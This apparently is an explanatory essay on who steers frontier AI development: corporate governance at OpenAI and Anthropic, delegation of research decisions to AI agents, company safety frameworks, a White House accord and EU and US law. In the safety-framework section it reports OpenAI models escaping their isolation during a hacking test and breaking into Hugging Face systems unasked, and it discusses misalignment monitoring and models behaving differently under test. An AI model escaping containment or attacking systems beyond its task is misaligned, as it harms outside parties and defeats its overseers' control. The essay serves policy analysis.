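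Nobody disputed that OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. But the company's value lay in its researchers and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and the board could not force the researchers or Microsoft to stay. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept control of a mission with hardly anyone to carry it out. Employees and an investor with no vote on the board therefore decided who would run OpenAI.

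The episode is weaker evidence about the direction of AI than people often assume. An independent review by a law firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the causes remain in dispute. The board also explained its decision badly. It might have prevailed if it had given staff a convincing reason and had a successor they respected. The directors did win some concessions. Altman agreed to the review and returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024.

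### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and ended the cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the corporation has the same mission as the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the shares but has much more formal power than its stake alone would give it, because it appoints the corporation's directors.

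The attorneys general of Delaware and California helped write those terms. They had a say in what happened to the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity. OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the nonprofit would keep control. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states. It considers one rule the most important: directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions.

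The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model it considers dangerous, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a strong veto, but it comes after the model has been built. The committee has no comparable power to make OpenAI train a different kind of model, and the rule about ignoring profits doesn't cover ordinary decisions about what to build. Even on safety, Stokel-Walker points out, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is fit for release.

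The Foundation's independence depends on who sits on its board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation and the company had almost identical boards and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. Two such directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, though Christiano observes the company's board meetings without a vote.

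The Foundation's legal control over the company is also incomplete. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation's right to dismiss them as non-exclusive, so others can also remove a director who puts the mission first. The public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, can't appoint or dismiss directors, or sue the company for neglecting its purpose. Delaware law allows such suits against a public benefit corporation only by shareholders who hold at least 2 percent of it, or $2 million worth of shares in a listed company if that is less.

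### From a share in Anthropic to a training run

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, became a listed company on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, divides control between its founders and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A decision to train a new model lies several steps away from the people who buy the shares:

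1. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each. Together these shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the general vote.
2. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share with the other 50.1 percent. It lets them elect three of the seven directors and decide most other questions put to shareholders.
3. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose their own successors. They hold a single Class T share, with which they elect and remove the other four directors.
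4. The seven directors oversee the company and supervise its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
5. Amodei and his executives set the strategy, divide computing power between projects and approve expensive training runs.
6. Researchers, working with AI agents, design the run and carry it out.

If every public investor voted for Anthropic to stop building office software and work only on medicine, the founders could still outvote them by 50.1 percent to 49.9. The investors' votes matter if the founders disagree with each other. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share of the vote is then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose that share if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days.

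The trustees couldn't order the change to medicine either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They could elect four directors who favoured medicine, and those directors could instruct Amodei or replace him. The directors would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, with the legal authority to act but a staff that might quit.

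The trust's power is also limited. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article on the filing, reports that the board's nominating committee can object to the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or to its removal of that director without cause. Anthropic's employees then vote. This gives them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees exercised by threatening to resign, though it covers only one seat.

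In practice, the trust has had less control than its share allows. In October 2026, before the flotation, one of its four board seats was empty, so it had chosen three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says Amodei could normally break a tie. The trust agreement was still secret then. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it could block major decisions under undisclosed rules.

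Changing Anthropic's legal purpose would require amending its certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware's general rule, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of shareholder votes approves it. At Anthropic, that would require approval from the board, most of whose members the trust normally chooses, and, in most circumstances, from the founders. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the governance structure need agreement from several parties. These requirements protect the purpose much better than Google's policy protected its weapons pledge. But the purpose is so broad that executives could turn from chatbots to medicine, or from medicine to military software, without amending it.

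### Agents that choose experiments

The last two steps in the chain are changing as developers use AI to do AI research. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research describe companies passing three kinds of work to AI agents: carrying out research, reviewing it, and deciding what to research and what to approve. Apollo tests AI systems, including for Anthropic and OpenAI.

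By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This means Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved the work. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Automation is least advanced in decision-making. People still set the higher-level directions and decide on matters such as releases, but in one Anthropic project agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the direction.

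Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over that role too, because people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 that people spend making decisions. If agents do the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, and human decisions take up over half of that. If agents work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours, and human decisions take up more than nine tenths. A company that wants to go faster then has little left to automate except the decisions. Anthropic has reported that about 80 percent of the time in Claude's sessions is already spent waiting for human input.

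The paper proposes two measures of how far companies have let agents set research directions. One is the level of automation, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Companies would report a level for each type of task and flag any line of research in which agents lead every task. Anthropic publishes only overall shares, which can hide such lines. If a company had 100 equal lines of research, the published figure would be 26 percent whether agents led 26 percent of the work in each line or all of the work in 26 of them, but only in the second case could agents take a research programme from idea to result by themselves.

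The second measure is which resources agents can use without asking anyone, especially computing power for experiments they choose, but also training runs and the tests developers use to evaluate models. An agent needs computing power to pursue its ideas, and with a large amount it could change how its successor learns.

Requiring a person to approve each decision may not be enough to keep people in control. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people must keep authority over the collective purposes of AI agents, and that those who hold this authority must answer to the people it affects.

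The paper's summary claims more than its evidence supports. It infers from the 26 percent figure that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, but the figure counts tasks that agents complete at someone's request. The paper uses "direction-setting" to mean choosing research questions and experiments, which is narrower than deciding what a company should build and for whom. Still, an agent that repeatedly chooses which experiments get computing power will influence which products are possible a year later, and no charter gives it that role. Apollo also has an interest in the paper's call for independent assessors, since it does such work itself, although that doesn't affect the case for publishing the two measures.

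### How much of the direction the companies consider

Company leaders have written about far more than the safety of a single product, so they can fairly object to the claim that nobody considers the direction of AI as a whole. Amodei published a long essay in 2024 on what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, democracy and work, and another, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. In a 2025 letter, Zuckerberg presented a choice between AI that gives individuals more power and AI that replaces much of society. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if no small group of companies, governments or individuals holds most of the power. Altman presents OpenAI's purchases of computing power, which are huge relative to its revenue, as part of a plan for universal prosperity.

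They answer the four questions unevenly:

| Company | What to build | For whom | How fast | Whether at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI and general-purpose tools | Everyone | In steps, with possible pauses | Assumes yes |
| Anthropic | Advanced AI | Humanity, over the long term | Amodei calls for pacing | Assumes yes |
| Google DeepMind | AI that benefits humanity | Humanity | No answer | Ruled out weapons until 2025 |
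| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Individuals | No answer | Assumes yes |
| xAI | AI that helps explain the universe | No clear answer | No answer | Assumes yes |

Most of the companies want to build a very capable general system, but none of their founding texts compares that goal with alternatives, such as a set of narrower tools for medicine and engineering. Saying that the system is for "everyone" also doesn't settle whose needs come first when computing power is scarce. Altman comes closest to giving other people a say when he writes that democratic processes, "not just" AI laboratories, should make the key decisions, but he names no decision that OpenAI would hand over. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hoped for a global conversation about how to govern advanced systems, share their benefits and share access to them, which are all questions that arise only after someone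 has decided to build the systems.

The companies treat that decision as settled because they expect other developers to build very powerful AI regardless, and think it better for careful developers to lead. OpenAI's Charter makes a version of this argument, saying that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that the company has to be at the cutting edge. Anthropic makes a similar case, while warning investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

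The argument is sound only if one company's restraint would make little difference to the others. In the race model it can make a difference, because an extra competitor can lead the rest to take fewer precautions. Amodei's call for pacing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can affect when powerful AI arrives. If the leading developers could agree to slow down, they could also discuss which systems not to build.

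## Company safety frameworks: which dangers they list and which they leave out

The leading developers have set out in their safety frameworks some conditions under which they would hold back a model. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at least twelve companies now have one. Some frameworks include promises to halt development, so they are a good place to look for limits on what a company will build.

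### From a named danger to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows four steps, shown here for biological weapons:

1. OpenAI names a danger and works out how it could arise. In this case, a model helps someone make and release a dangerous microbe.
2. It sets thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.
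3. Staff test the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around refusals.
4. A group of senior staff judges which level the model has reached. At High, OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

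The senior staff only make recommendations. OpenAI's leaders take the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in much the same way but adds alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level, in case a model crosses that level between two rounds of testing. Anthropic used to prescribe particular safeguards for each level and found this too rigid. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, for example that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

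In each company, managers decide whether the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement. A critique in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google DeepMind also relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

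According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of their hacking abilities. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and announced stronger safeguards for its release.

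A framework can therefore slow a company down. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the threshold, because the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have forced OpenAI to act anyway. The halt was also only partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new security rules. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were strong enough.

### What is on the lists

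Anthropic sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of AI research and misalignment. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to slow its training.

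These lists are short compared with the range of harms researchers have described. The MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery et al., 2024) sorts risks from dozens of existing classifications into seven domains. The table shows which of these domains the companies' thresholds and safeguards fall into, though a few placements are debatable.

| MIT domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
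| Discrimination and toxic content | None | None | None |
| Privacy and security | Theft of models | Theft of models | Theft of models |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Malicious use | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction, including dependence on AI | None | None | None |
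| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Sudden shifts in the global balance of power | None | Mentions structural risk, without its own threshold |
| Safety and failures of AI systems | Misalignment, automated research | Self-improving AI, misalignment | Misalignment, automated research |

Most of the dangers listed in the frameworks fall under malicious use and the safety of AI systems. No company has a threshold for effects on employment, people's growing dependence on AI, or environmental damage. Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' wider public statements, where almost none mentioned the concentration of power.

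Anthropic comes closest to covering concentrated power. One reason it gives for its threshold on automated research is that very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For models at that level, it recommends controls that even a company's chief executive can't easily get around. But these controls are meant to stop insiders from causing a catastrophe, so they wouldn't stop a company from becoming extremely powerful by selling a safe and popular product.

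Published comparisons of the frameworks have looked more at procedure than at which dangers they list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, nine cover how often to test models, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover how testers should draw out a model's full abilities. METR includes Anthropic among the eight with halting conditions, which fits the company's earlier policy better than its present one. The counts don't measure how strict the provisions are.

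### Why slow harms fail the test

OpenAI says it tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Suppose AI cost three million office workers $50,000 a year each. Together they would lose $300 billion in two years, which might count as severe, though economists would subtract whatever employers and customers gained. Job losses on this scale would still fail the last criterion, because they would build up gradually and governments could compensate people. They would probably also fail the measurability criterion, because testers can find out whether a model is able to do an accountant's work, but not how many employers will dismiss their accountants.

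OpenAI used the same criteria to drop persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, but it argues against very costly security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

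There are good reasons for a short list. Outsiders can ask whether a model has reached a defined threshold and whether the promised safeguards exist, whereas a promise to prevent inequality would be almost impossible to enforce against one company. Severe harms also deserve priority because deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be undone, while governments can support people who lose their jobs. Companies also address other harms outside these frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI studies how its products affect users' emotional well-being. But neither company's framework commits it to holding back a model because of what this work finds.

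The lists have grown in some respects. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. OpenAI, however, removed persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research. The additions all concern what an individual model can do, so they don't bring the companies closer to covering employment or dependence.

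The argument from measurement has also weakened, because companies now struggle to measure even the dangers they list. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a company is willing to rely on judgement for this threshold, the lack of a precise test is a poor reason to ignore other harms.

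Critics can say that the companies tend to govern only harms that someone has already named, defined and given a test. The companies have taken some steps to address this. OpenAI studies dangers it can't yet measure well, such as models that perform differently in safety tests than in real use. Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests partly because they might miss emerging risks.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can identify a danger and still leave a route to it poorly guarded. OpenAI had correctly identified cyberattacks as a danger, but it concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. The models escaped during a safety test, which OpenAI had not guarded well enough.

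### Harm without a dangerous model

Structural risk arises from the way AI changes incentives and power, and better testing would not help with it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that people usually divide AI's dangers into accidents and misuse, and so look for a faulty system or someone who means harm. They wanted people also to ask how AI changes the situation in which everyone acts.

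One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country can deter a nuclear attack if its enemy can't find and destroy all of its submarines and mobile missile launchers. AI that analyses sensor data could make them easier to find. A government that feared losing its weapons might then feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, even if the software worked perfectly and nobody wanted a war. The AI's developer would not discover this danger by testing for biological weapons or misalignment.

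Harm can also build up across many products. Suppose ten developers each release a model that leads employers to cut 3 percent of a country's office jobs. Each developer could accurately report that its own model had a modest effect, but employers would have cut 30 percent of the jobs in total.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this reasoning further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, who can bargain or strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, any organisation that kept relying on people would fall behind, so each would have a reason to replace them.

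People would then have less power to object. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens satisfied. Those companies could use their wealth to influence politics, which would make it harder for voters to restore the balance through law. Culture could change too, as people spent more time with AI-generated material. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their future in this way, even if no AI system seized power.

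This argument is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role. Voters could also act while they still have influence. Retired people keep substantial political power in many democracies although few employers need their labour, which suggests that economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. But they live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and their position would be weaker if almost nobody worked.

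The frameworks already contain thresholds that depend on more than the test results of a single model, which suggests that companies could reasonably be expected to include harms like these, even though no developer controls the whole economy. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, covers the overall pace of AI progress. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly caused progress to double in speed.

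In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds for the acceleration of AI research, so the frameworks do address how fast AI should develop, at least when progress becomes extreme. These thresholds also show that a company can commit to monitoring a trend that its model tests can't capture. Developers could do something similar for employment by tracking how their customers use AI to replace staff, although deciding when to act would be harder.

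### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

A threshold matters only if the company keeps its promise about what happens when a model reaches it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

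Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

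Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its automated research threshold in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

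The promise doesn't cover a close rival whose precautions are poor or unknown. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this situation as a race in which a developer with a small lead takes fewer precautions than it would like. Anthropic has in effect told its competitors that it may behave as the model predicts. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so. However, outsiders have less to hold it to, because continuing development in this situation wouldn't break its promise.

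In August, OpenAI slowed its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and two weeks after announcing the pause it was preparing Astra for release. This is some evidence against Anthropic's argument, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

The other two companies also allow themselves to take rivals' models into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind can consider whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, because its own release would then add less risk.

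That reasoning can be right for each company and still lead to a bad result. If a criminal can already use one unprotected model, protecting a second or third achieves little, so eventually none of the models has strong protection. These clauses make competition between developers a reason to relax a safeguard, although it is also one of the risks that the frameworks leave out.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months in place of the old promise. In each report, it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

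In October 2026, METR reviewed part of one of these reports in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

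Reviewers can expose a weakness, but the current policy gives them no power to stop a model. The old policy would have required Anthropic to act if a weakness left a model without adequate safeguards, while the current one mainly requires the company to explain itself.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in concluding that it should keep developing AI. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the leaked prospectus warning investors of catastrophic risks also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. This interest doesn't make the company's argument about careless rivals wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check that argument.

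### The White House accord

Anthropic says governments or other third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Parts of the frameworks are already law, and OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's requirements and those of the EU code of practice. The US federal government has taken a lighter approach.

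On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord was one page long, with the signatures on a separate page.

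It describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
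3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The dangers that Mascellino reports are much the same as those in the companies' own frameworks. The signatories added the danger of models entering systems in unintended ways after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mascellino does not report any mention of discrimination, employment, dependence on AI or the concentration of power.

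The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, the White House adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

All four layers concern how companies check the models they have decided to build. The first could affect whether a model goes ahead if monitoring during training revealed a serious danger, but no layer sets a level at which a company must stop. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work and has no role in deciding whether the product is worth having. A company could satisfy every layer while building AI to replace as many workers as possible, or while gaining control of most of an industry.

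The accord does give the six companies a place to discuss such questions, because they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. OpenAI has separately promised policy proposals for "pacing the frontier", which would combine collective action by the leading developers with government measures that change their incentives. The stated aim is for safety measures to keep up with the models' capabilities, so the companies could agree on how fast AI should develop without discussing what those capabilities are for.

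## Laws and national strategies: what governments regulate and what they promote

Governments can order a company to stop, though they don't use that power in the voluntary White House accord. They set out their views on AI in laws, which limit particular harms, and in national strategies, which describe what a country hopes to gain. Different officials tend to write the laws and the strategies, so a government can restrict some uses of AI and fund many others without considering them together.

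### How the EU sorts AI by risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest binding law on AI. Regulators elsewhere had mostly written ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

| Level | Examples | What the law requires |
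|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan | Risk management, sound data, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost nothing new |

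A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or if people use it in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

These areas are narrower than their names suggest. For example, software that helps a manager choose which accountant to dismiss is high-risk, but software that replaces all the firm's accountants is not, because it makes no decision about any individual.

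The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This exemption covers private contractors as well as armies, but the Act does apply if the police later use the same system. The exemption has a legal reason, which is that EU countries run their own defence policies. But it leaves out the area of science and technology on which, according to Stirling and his co-authors, governments spend the most.

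The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, and most development and testing before a product goes on sale. A company can therefore develop a system for reading employees' emotions without breaking the ban, as long as it doesn't sell the system, use it or test it in real workplaces. The rules are stricter for the largest general-purpose models. Their developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold for computing power. They may have to do this before the model exists, but they don't need permission to train it.

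### Adding a new use to the list

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by itself, through a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already on the list, as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 7 — Amendments to Annex III*. It must also threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed.

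If landlords started using AI to choose tenants, the Commission could argue that housing is an essential service and add that use on its own authority. But if millions of lonely adults came to depend on AI companions, that use wouldn't fit any of the eight areas, so Parliament and the governments would have to amend the Act, which usually takes much longer.

Critics accuse regulators, like the companies, of a known-risk focus, which means governing only harms that already have a name and a test. The procedure for adding uses partly supports this criticism, because the Commission has to fit a new danger into categories that legislators drew up before they had seen it. But the Commission can act before anyone has been harmed. When it judges a new use, it considers how many people the use could affect and how easily they could undo the damage, as well as whether the use has already caused harm.

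### The systemic risks in the code of practice

Classifying AI systems by use works badly for general-purpose models, because one model can have thousands of uses. The EU AI Act gives developers of these models separate duties. It adds more duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

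A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, though the Act's own duties still apply to it. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
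- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

They also have to look for others:

1. The developer lists harms its model could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include damage to the environment, to economic security and to democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power.
2. It examines the nature of each harm, including whether it arises specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
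3. It considers the sources of the harm, such as what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it.
4. It decides which of these harms are systemic, and assesses them along with the four that the code names.

The code tells developers to search for dangers nobody has defined, which is the best evidence against the charge that regulators look only at known risks. Its examples include structural risks that the companies' own frameworks mostly leave out. However, the developer decides which risks to keep, and it could drop concentration of power at the last step by concluding that this risk comes from market share and not from its model's abilities. The developer also sets the level at which a systemic risk becomes unacceptable.

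The four risks named in the code give companies less discretion over which risks to assess. By signing it, OpenAI took on a duty to assess harmful manipulation, only months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

### A ban that followed the harm

Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made so many sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases of children, that several governments opened investigations. In July the EU amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. This raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the spread of such tools as the reason for an urgent ban.

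Under the ban, a company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as filtering requests and acting on reports of misuse. An app that lets customers try on clothes is legal if it exposes no intimate parts, or if the people shown have freely consented. The legislators added that the ban should not stop developers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

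The law therefore takes a product off the market without restricting the underlying technology. This is sensible because the same capability can help make anatomical simulations for doctors. The EU decided whether to allow one use of image generators at all, but only years after companies had decided to build them and release them to the public.

The same amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the eight listed areas moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up bodies to check compliance. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation doesn't count as one.

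The amendment's new bans applied from December 2, 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. By contrast, most of the high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them in April 2021. Legislators can act fast against a harm that has visible victims and a simple definition. Discrimination in hiring is just as well known, but officials need a standard to recognise it in a particular piece of software, and experts take years to agree on one.

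### Rules in California and China

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policy in seven countries and the EU, and finds that many of the binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law.

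California's law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists three causes: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion in one night would count, but a million frauds costing $2,000 each would not, because they would be separate incidents. The law requires companies to keep their promises about the dangers already in their frameworks, and adds few new dangers.

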